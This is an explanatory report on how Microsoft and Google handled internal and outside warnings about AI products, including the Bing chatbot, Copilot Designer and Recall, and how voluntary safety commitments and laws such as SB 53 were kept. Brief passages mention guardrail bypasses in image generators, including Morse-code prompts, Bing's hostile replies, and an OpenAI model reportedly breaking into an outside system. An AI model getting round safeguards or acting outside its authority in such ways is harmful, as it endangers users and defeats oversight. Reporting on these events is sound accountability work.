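Ethics and Society was a responsible AI team inside Microsoft's AI organisation. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and Ethics and Society helped product designers apply them. One former member told Platformer that product staff often could not see how the principles applied to them, and that the team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed. It had designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause. More recently it had been looking for risks in Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology.

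In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people, mostly by moving members to other groups. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained why in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, arguing that the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society and that those effects were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery replied, because "the pressures remain the same."

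The recording is unusually good evidence of a motive because Montgomery was explaining the decision to the people it affected, not to the press. It was made before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Microsoft was already hurrying before the public rush to build chatbots began. Nadella had decided over the summer that the technology was ready and had pushed every product team to adopt it.

Montgomery also told the team that it was "not going away" but "evolving", with more of the work moving into the groups that built products. A reasonable argument for this was that specialists who sit with engineers every day may notice a problem earlier than a central team would. Google gave a similar reason when it moved some of its responsibility staff in 2024. But specialists in product groups may then answer to a manager whose main task is to ship the product.

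The remaining members joined daily meetings with the Bing team. Montgomery assured them by email in December that their work was still vital and that more teams would need their help. After the launch, they recorded lingering concerns that users might depend on the chatbot too much, that wrong answers might mislead them, and that some might think it was human because it called itself "I" and used emojis. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft told them on a video call that it was eliminating the team.

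Microsoft closed the team as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. Neither Platformer nor The Times reported that the company was punishing the team for its criticism, and members said they had generally tried to support product development. They thought Microsoft's leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as the company tried to release AI tools faster than its rivals. Around the same time, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote to colleagues that worrying about problems they could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". Microsoft had taken roughly this approach weeks earlier, when it fixed Bing's most embarrassing fault after release.

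Microsoft told Platformer that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, but it gave no figure. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft that were still working on AI risks. Crampton told The Times that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. That total is hard to compare with the seven people who lost their jobs, because it may include engineers who spend a few hours a month on the subject. Current and former employees complained more narrowly that Microsoft no longer had a team dedicated to connecting its principles to the design of its products.

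### What Microsoft's transparency reports disclose

Microsoft began publishing an annual account of this work in May 2024 (Hutson and Crampton, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2025). The third and latest edition, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), came out on 1 September 2026.

Microsoft has since published more detailed information than its critics had in 2023. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, along with more than 450 sensitive uses under its Responsible AI Standard. In 2025, its security response centre received over 11,000 reports of possible problems and opened full AI safety or security cases on more than 600. Microsoft also published how it classified those cases, including 28% as "not a vulnerability" and 13% as harm caused by AI.

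It does not do the same for its reviews before release. Microsoft breaks down the sensitive uses by subject, such as health care or AI agents, but does not give the number that reviewers delayed, restricted or refused. The case studies of its own models and products cover only ones it went on to release. Microsoft describes its responsible AI staff, from a council of senior executives down to "champions" in product groups, without giving a headcount. It says it updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, but not how many employees have raised one.

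Some of the report's contents resemble concerns that staff had years earlier. Microsoft's researchers found that people who used AI to complete a task reported doing less critical thinking, a harm that employees predicted in 2022. A new policy on sensitive interactions requires measures to prevent chatbots from behaving too much like humans and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. In 2023, the Ethics and Society team had been concerned that users might take Bing for a person. The report does not trace the research or the policy to the employees' warnings. Those warnings may have influenced the work, or Microsoft may have reached the same concerns by watching how people used its products.

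### Whether publicity worked better than internal warnings

Staff warned Microsoft for months, but there is no report that this delayed the launch. Microsoft did change the product after users and journalists complained for a little over a week. The two groups were complaining about different things, so the difference in Microsoft's response doesn't by itself show that publicity was more effective than internal dissent.

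The employees' documents were about disinformation and critical thinking. Microsoft could not have addressed those concerns by limiting conversations to five questions, because a single false answer can mislead someone. A serious response might have meant delaying the chatbot or keeping it out of search, where each point of market share was worth $2 billion a year. Limiting conversations was quicker and cheaper, and the company could reverse it at any time.

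Publicity did not achieve much either. The cap on chat length was only a partial change, and it did not last. By March, Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new since the relaunch, so the bad press did not obviously hurt the business. Microsoft had gone further with an earlier chatbot, Tay, which it quickly withdrew after users prompted it to give racist replies. Public embarrassment can therefore produce a reversal, but Microsoft had much less reason to withdraw Bing, which was central to its plans.

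A fairer comparison would look at how Microsoft responded to different reports of the same fault. Gupta's complaint nearly allows this, because in November he described the same sort of hostility that Roose and O'Brien described in February. Microsoft still launched the product after he posted on a support forum, but it acted within days when they published in major news outlets. This suggests that the size of the audience mattered more than the information. However, this is only one forum post, and the people building Bing may never have read it. Microsoft also had many more complaints to go on by February, when it was testing the chatbot with users in more than 169 countries.

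Successful objections can also go unnoticed. If a tester finds a fault and an engineer fixes it before release, users never encounter it and nobody has a reason to leak the story. Bing's link to search results may be an example. Crampton presented it as a way to make the chatbot more accurate. Staff had worried about accuracy, among other things, but she did not say that their objections had prompted the link.

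A dispute over another product shows how hard it is to count such cases. In 2022 the Ethics and Society team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate an artist's work almost perfectly if a user typed the artist's name and a medium such as painting. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for the work of artists whose names people searched for. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before launching the tool in a few test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. If both accounts are right, the memo changed the product, but not in the ways the team had proposed, and the public heard about it only because someone leaked the memo.

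Microsoft's 2026 report contains a clearer example of a change before release. A team testing the image generator MAI-Image-1 found that it could add children to scenes when the user had not asked for them. The team made the safety filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. This was routine testing by people whose managers had asked them to look for such problems, and the stricter filter did not threaten the launch. The employees who objected to Bing chat were questioning whether Microsoft should put a chatbot in a search engine at all, and there is no public example of the company giving way on a question of that size.

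## An engineer's warning about Microsoft's image generator, 2023–2024

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent three months telling the company that its image generator, Copilot Designer, produced harmful pictures. Microsoft kept the product available. In March 2024, he wrote to a regulator and to Microsoft's board, and the press covered his letters. Within two days, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had complained about. He had already described some of those prompts to colleagues, so his case allows a closer comparison of private and public warnings than the Bing chat case does.

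### What Jones found

In March 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator, the tool discussed in the Ethics and Society team's memo about living artists, and later renamed it Copilot Designer. In autumn 2023 the company switched it to DALL-E 3, a new image model from OpenAI. Jones did not work on the product and tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

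Outsiders had already found people abusing the tool. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) counted 254 posts linking to the tool on one board of the forum 4chan in the first days of October. Microsoft replied that some people were using the tool "in ways that were not intended" and that the company was adding guardrails and filters.

Jones's first discovery also involved deliberate misuse. He found a way round some of DALL-E 3's guardrails that let him create violent images. He later found that Copilot Designer also added harmful content to harmless requests. He reported in Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to the board with earlier letters attached, that the prompt "car accident" had produced a woman kneeling in front of a car in her underwear. A prompt about teenagers playing a game of assassins with assault rifles produced "endless images" of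 children with realistic guns, and "pro choice" produced pictures he called insensitive or alarming. He sent the board more than 200 examples.

Microsoft could not blame these images on misuse, because someone who asks for a picture of a car accident is not trying to evade a filter. OpenAI had also disclosed part of the problem in October 2023, when it wrote that harmless prompts could occasionally lead the model to produce suggestive images, especially of women. Jones complained that Microsoft knew this and still marketed Copilot as suitable for everyone. A recent Super Bowl advertisement had used the line "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." Jones gave no figure for how often ordinary users would see such images.

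### Three months of reports

Jones reported the way round the guardrails to his managers on 1 December 2023. They told him to file it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. GeekWire published the reply he received that day, which closed the case. It said that the Report It Now staff watched for threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, that the problem he had reported did not seem to affect either, and that he should try OpenAI's website.

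He sent the details to OpenAI through its website on 9 December and heard nothing. Five days later he published an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He told his managers about the letter. He says that shortly afterwards his manager told him Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete it immediately and would email him its reasons. He deleted it, but says the email never came.

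Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied this demand in its statements to GeekWire, but said it had wanted to test Jones's concerns "before escalating it publicly" and that a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI. In March, Jones still did not know whether OpenAI's board had received the letter itself.

In late January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media linked them to a group that used image tools including Microsoft's. On 30 January Jones wrote to two US senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington state, calling the images an example of the abuse he had warned about. He asked the government to set up a system for reporting AI risks and to protect employees who used it. He met Senate staff the following month.

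Jones also kept raising the problem inside Microsoft. On 14 February he wrote on an internal channel for reaching senior leaders that the company should take Copilot Designer off the market while it fixed the product. He quoted Satya Nadella's comment on the Swift images, "we have to act." The post received over 70,000 views. Jones also reported problems to the Office of Responsible AI and met the senior managers in charge of the product. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to the Microsoft board committee that dealt with social and public policy.

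### Microsoft's reporting channels

Microsoft said that it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended that Jones use them. It also said that it had investigated his report and found that his technique did not get past the safety filters in any of its image products. OpenAI said much the same about its own systems. Neither the companies nor Jones, in his letters, described the technique, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. The companies were responding to the December report and did not address his later complaint about harmless prompts.

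Jones replied that he had used the channels, and the message closing his case supports him. His managers had sent him to a system for network security, where the person who read his report decided it was outside their job. By his account, the Office of Responsible AI's reporting address forwarded messages to five employees, who gave no tracking number and had no known deadline for replying. He also said a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him that the office did not pass on reports about the product to the people who ran it.

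Microsoft had a central tool for staff to flag sensitive uses of AI, but Jones knew of nothing similar for tracking faults in released products until they were fixed. If he was right, the company could review a product carefully before launch and still have no reliable way of hearing from its engineers afterwards. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had arranged for Jones to meet responsible AI staff, according to *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. Jones had said on 30 January that nobody had contacted him about his concerns, so these meetings may have come later.

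### What he asked for and what changed

Jones mainly asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he suggested that it at least warn users about the known risks and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He also asked the board for three independent inquiries.

| Request | Known outcome |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the product until safeguards improve | Microsoft never withdrew it |
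| Warn users about known risks | Not done by 6 March 2024, and no public record of a later response |
| Raise the age rating | Not done by 6 March 2024, and no public record of a later response |
| Investigate the legal department's demand, the marketing of risky products and the reporting channels | No public record that the board did so |
| Strengthen the safeguards | Microsoft blocked some prompts by 8 March |

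The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but would not comment further (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*).

CNBC broke the story on 6 March and found that Jones's prompts still worked. By 8 March, Copilot was refusing "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. It also refused to generate images of children playing assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose their access after repeated violations. Stuff (2024) tried the three short prompts and confirmed they no longer worked. Microsoft told CNBC that it was "continuously monitoring" and adding controls, but did not credit Jones.

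Reporters could still generate much of what he had objected to. CNBC got images of car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces, and the prompt "automobile accident" produced women in lacy clothing sitting on wrecked cars. The generator could also still make images that might infringe Disney's copyright. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reported that the generator refused the prompt "automobile accident" but accepted "can you generate an image of an automobile accident".

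These results suggest that Microsoft had mostly blocked particular wordings and had not stopped the model from adding harmful content. Such a filter can also block harmless requests. Someone who typed "pro life" for an innocent reason now got a refusal and a notice that the system sometimes blocked safe content by mistake.

Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT used the same OpenAI model but that its own safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. This strengthens his case against Microsoft, since a close partner had apparently built better safeguards, but it weakens the argument in his December letter that adding filters to a dangerous model was not enough.

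### What the dates show

Microsoft introduced the new blocks fourteen weeks after Jones's first report. He had named "pro choice" and the assassins prompt in an internal post on 14 February, and both still worked when CNBC tried them three weeks later. Microsoft blocked both within two days of the publicity. The company already had the information, so it is unlikely to have acted because it had just learned of the fault.

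It is harder to say which kind of attention mattered. Jones's letters to the FTC and the board went out on the day the story appeared, so concern about a regulator or questions from a director may have contributed. Google had also just stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after a public outcry over historically inaccurate pictures, and Jones cited this to the board as the example to follow. Microsoft may already have been preparing some of the blocks, although the timing makes that seem less likely.

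Two other episodes also suggest that Microsoft responded to publicity. The company said it had strengthened its safety systems within about a week of the Swift images appearing. Josh McDuffie, an artist outside the company, said in late December that he had spent weeks reporting ways to make the tool produce gruesome pictures of politicians and had received no answer. Private complaints seem to have achieved little, whether or not they came from an employee.

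Still, Jones had done the testing and supplied the story, so his dissent probably caused the partial change, though only after it became public. Anyone with access to Copilot Designer could have found the same images, but as an insider he also knew how badly the reporting channels worked. There is no public sign that this part of his complaint led to anything.

He kept his job, according to AIWI's undated account. He told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower, though whistleblower laws may not cover a complaint about a product that is unsafe but legal. OpenAI eventually met with him and later thanked him publicly for finding that users could bypass its image safeguards by writing prompts in Morse code.

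### Recall and its outside critics

Two months after Jones's letters, Microsoft faced objections to another product, mainly from security researchers outside the company. On 20 May 2024 it announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to release it to customers on 18 June, on a new line of computers called Copilot+ PCs.

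To make the pictures searchable, Recall extracted their text and saved it in a database on the computer. Microsoft stressed that the data stayed on the device. But Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, showed that the text was unencrypted and that two lines of code could steal it, as CyberInsider reported. Willison (2024) explained that malware could now target a single file containing a huge amount of valuable information. Without Recall, a thief would have had to search many programs and would not have found messages that the owner had read and deleted. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a free tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data.

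Microsoft changed Recall's design on 7 June, within a week of Willison's post about Beaumont's findings. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to prove they were present through the Windows Hello sign-in system before searching their history. Microsoft also encrypted the search database and had Windows decrypt the pictures only after that check. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, it postponed the general preview and said that volunteer testers would get the feature first.

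Further changes followed in September. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes moving the decryption and searching into an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read. Users could now remove Recall completely, and a filter meant to avoid saving passwords and card numbers was on by default. Microsoft's own security team and an outside firm tested the design by attacking it. Microsoft had also completed a responsible AI impact assessment but did not say when, though its own rules required one early in a project. It released the first preview to testers in November and Recall to the public in April 2025, ten months late.

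The researchers got Microsoft to change much more than Jones did, though still only in part. Their influence is also easier to trace, because the encrypted database and the sign-in check directly addressed the flaw they had demonstrated. Being outsiders probably helped them, because no manager could tell Hagenah to delete his tool. But the cases differ in other ways. Recall had not yet reached customers, so Microsoft could delay it without taking away something people already used. Anyone could verify the flaw by running a few lines of code, whereas people can disagree about which pictures are harmful. Microsoft had also declared security its top priority that month, and a feature that helped thieves would have made this hard to believe.

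The dispute over Recall continued in March 2026, when Hagenah sent Microsoft a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. Once the user has signed in, the enclave passes decrypted material to an ordinary Windows program that displays it. Hagenah's tool inserts code into that program and copies what arrives, without breaking the encryption or the enclave and without needing administrator rights. "The vault door is titanium," he wrote, but "the wall next to it is drywall", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. He also found he could extract screenshots and read some metadata without the Windows Hello check.

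Microsoft closed Hagenah's case on 3 April, saying the behaviour fell within Recall's documented design. Microsoft has a point, because in a 2024 document it described the display program as "untrusted" and outside the enclave. An attacker also needs to be running code in the user's account already. But Microsoft promised in the same document that the design restricted malware trying to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is roughly what Hagenah's tool does. PC Gamer suggested that a full fix would probably mean rebuilding basic parts of Windows.

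Recall remains available, but fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers can run it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. A brief German news item, *Windows 11* (2026), reported in November that Microsoft apparently planned to offer it more widely after further changes. Microsoft is also testing an app called Project Pantheon, which Huculak (2026) described in October in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*. The app would avoid automatic screenshots by letting people search only the material they had chosen to save.

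## Voluntary safety commitments since 2023 and whether they were kept

In July 2023 Google and Microsoft promised the White House that they would test their AI systems before release and empower the staff who look for harms. That March, Google had opened Bard to the public over its reviewers' objections, and Microsoft had closed its Ethics and Society team. The July promise was a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces, often made to a government. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all made more of these commitments over the next two years. Outsiders learned how Google had reviewed Bard only through leaks, but several groups have compared the companies' public commitments with what the companies later published.

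### What the companies promised

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes promises "which the companies have chosen to undertake immediately". On the day of the July announcement, the AP pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), published by PBS, that some of the promises called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

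At the British government's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

A month later 16 companies, again including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would handle the most severe risks from its models. The UK prime minister said the commitments would "ensure" the companies provided transparency and accountability, as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024).

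Some of these promises were much easier to check than others.

| Promise | Made at | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test systems before release, "in part by independent experts" | White House | Only if the company says who tested what, and when |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | White House | Barely, since publishing the details could help a thief |
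| Report on each system's "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use" | White House | Yes, but the promise had no deadline |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | White House | No, because nobody said how much research would be enough |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | Yes |
| Hold back a model if the company cannot keep its risks below set thresholds | Seoul | Only if the company publishes the thresholds and its test results |

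### How the safety frameworks work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It reported that those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all contain capability thresholds. To set a threshold, a company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and decides what test result would show that a model has it. The company then tests its models as it develops them. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's weights or filters on its answers. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company should stop developing or releasing the model.

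The wording often leaves each of these steps to the company's judgment. Google writes in its framework that if "we assess" that a model has reached a dangerous level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, it would "aim to share" relevant information with appropriate authorities where this would help. If outsiders learned that Google had told no government about a dangerous model, they could not show that it had broken this promise, because Google might have judged that the risk was not material or that sharing would not help.

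Many frameworks also let a company consider its competitors' models when it assesses the risk of its own. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found this in the policies of all four companies and in those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The reasoning is that a model that can help with cyberattacks adds little danger if a rival already offers one. This may be true of one release, but if every company reasons this way, a single careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

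### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, which they drew from the wording of the eight promises. The promise on outside reports of faults, for example, became two questions: whether a company paid people for finding weaknesses, and whether its existing reward scheme covered AI. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to the promises' vague wording.

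The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Google scored 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The earlier group had slightly more time, but the researchers thought a more likely reason for the gap was that those companies' practices already fitted the promises better.

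Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average score of 92%. That average is inflated because half the companies made no such models, and most of those got full marks automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still the best result for any promise. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, depending on whether Palantir gets no points or full marks. Meta scored zero, Google and Amazon 33%, and Microsoft 67%. Companies averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report faults, even though they have every reason to advertise such rewards.

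A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so some companies may have kept promises without getting credit. Only one of the eight promises committed companies to publishing anything. Security teams in particular have good reasons not to disclose how they protect model weights.

The method could also be too generous. The White House text committed companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", and only Google and Inflection got the point for this. Google got it for documents showing that it had built safety assessments into its process before launching a model. Bard's launch had also included an assessment, but the press had reported that the head of Google's reviewers removed a recommendation to block the launch. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so their scores reflected whether a company described a safety team with resources or authority,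 but not whether the company acted on the team's advice.

It is also unclear how much the promises changed companies' behavior. Every company got the point for reporting what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments include public progress reports, partly so that outsiders could see whether the commitments had made a difference.

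### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival systems on standard tests. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. By the time she spoke, Google had opened the model to users of the free version of Gemini.

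Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. On 28 April it added a fuller account, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August, 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories wanted Google to set firm deadlines for publishing its safety evaluations. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). It also confirmed that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release.

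Whether Google broke its promises depends on how strictly one reads them. The White House commitments required a report on each major new model but set no date for it, and Google published one. At Seoul, companies had agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks. Google had mentioned outside testers without saying whether any worked for a government, so the legislators had a stronger case on this point. The delay also defeated much of the purpose of the promise, because people used the model for three weeks without any published account of its safety tests. Google had used the word "experiment" in much the same way to defend the launch of Bard.

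Google did not set the deadlines the legislators asked for, but it published a model card for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the day of the release in November 2025. The letter may have contributed, though EU documentation rules already applied to Google, and a California law requiring prompt publication was six weeks from taking effect.

### Newer ratings of the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The paper acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field, but calculated that a company could reach 51% by copying its peers' best practice on every criterion. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly justifying the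 change. Six companies that had promised a framework had not published one.

In the study, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded only what the documents promised, so a company could score well by promising a lot even if it did little of it. SaferAI had also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework, which ranked third.

The most recent broad rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), was published in July and covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, ranging from risk assessment to the harms their products already cause. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a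 C+. The index did not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

| Company | White House promises kept, on public evidence to 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety practice in 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

Wang's team gave a point for any adequate public evidence of a step, while SaferAI assessed how closely a company's rules matched those of an industry in which mistakes kill people, so the lower scores in the second column don't mean that the companies got worse. The ratings also differ on Google and Meta. Meta's framework is slightly more explicit, such as in describing how a disaster might unfold, but the index's experts thought Google's overall practice was clearly better.

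The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral judge of AI companies. A company's rating depends partly on whether it answered the institute's survey and whether its leaders endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. But these are only two of 37 indicators, and the experts' main criticisms don't depend on them. The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement, a criticism that bears directly on the Bard case.

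The experts also found that Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". The companies had written the pledges themselves, so they could change them. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The pledge to pause was probably the most important promise in the frameworks, since it was the only one that could force a company to give up a product.

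### When promises became duties

California turned part of the Seoul promise into law. Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, including a summary of their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. If the law had applied in March 2025, Google could not have released its model with only a promise to publish a model card later. It might have argued that an experimental release did not count, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that would be a hard case to make for a chatbot open to the public.

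The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Stelling and colleagues noted that it was still legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. Companies may even benefit from writing vague commitments, since a promise only to "consider" a safeguard is hard to break. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law so far.

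*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened California's bill before it passed. The law protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. For the most part, an incident counts only if somebody is hurt. Developers must report losing control of a model, for instance, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developers in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Hacking a company's computers may meet neither test. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety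 law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply when an OpenAI model broke into an outside system in 2026. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. He had also written a broader bill, which the governor vetoed.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report an incident.

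Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still obey the Act and show that it does so in another way.

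Signatories have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. The Act itself allowed the European Commission to start fining providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, by up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3% would be more than $10 billion. A penalty of that size is far more likely to make a company delay a product than California's $1 million penalty.

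As these deadlines approached, companies wrote fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute noted new detail from Google DeepMind on models that manipulate people, and from Meta on how it identifies risks. In the same period, both companies weakened their pledges to pause. They may have been reluctant to leave such a demanding promise in a document that a regulator could now enforce. But the pledges also became harder to keep as competition grew, and neither company has said that the law was the reason.

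### The case for voluntary promises

The best argument for voluntary promises is that governments can get them quickly. The White House secured its commitments eight months after ChatGPT appeared, while California didn't pass SB 53 until September 2025. In the meantime, the promises at least covered testing and reporting, and the companies had said they would keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments on similar grounds (Tech Monitor, 2024). He called them an important step but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

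Voluntary commitments are also flexible. Wang and colleagues noted that companies can try different ways of meeting them and can aim for more than avoiding a lawsuit, which matters when nobody knows which safety measures work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for legislators, who may entrench a bad rule if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting companies design their own safeguards and making them publish the evidence, so that later laws can build on what worked. The drawback of flexibility is that it also allowed four companies to rewrite their pledges to pause.

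A public promise gives critics something to hold a company to, but only if it is precise. The UK legislators could accuse Google of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro only because it had made the Seoul commitments, and Google had to respond by explaining who had tested the model and when. Critics could not make a similar accusation about Google's promise to prioritise research on risks to society, since any amount of research would satisfy it. Wang and colleagues pointed to an easy improvement that Anthropic had already made, a public page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about them.

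## Microsoft, its staff and the Israeli military, 2024–2025

Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In September 2025 the company cited that rule when it disabled some of the cloud and AI services it sold to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Employees had campaigned against those sales for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them, but it acted only after journalists reported that Israeli intelligence was storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Both the employees and the journalists can claim some credit for the decision.

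### What the campaign asked for

The employees' group No Azure for Apartheid is named after Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. The group grew out of a petition circulated among current and former staff in 2024, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft cracks down on Gaza protests*. In *Microsoft: End Complicity in Apartheid and Genocide*, it demanded that Microsoft end all Azure contracts with the Israeli military and government, disclose its ties to them and submit to an independent audit, call publicly for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza, and protect employees and their freedom of speech. More than 1,000 employees had signed a petition for the ceasefire.

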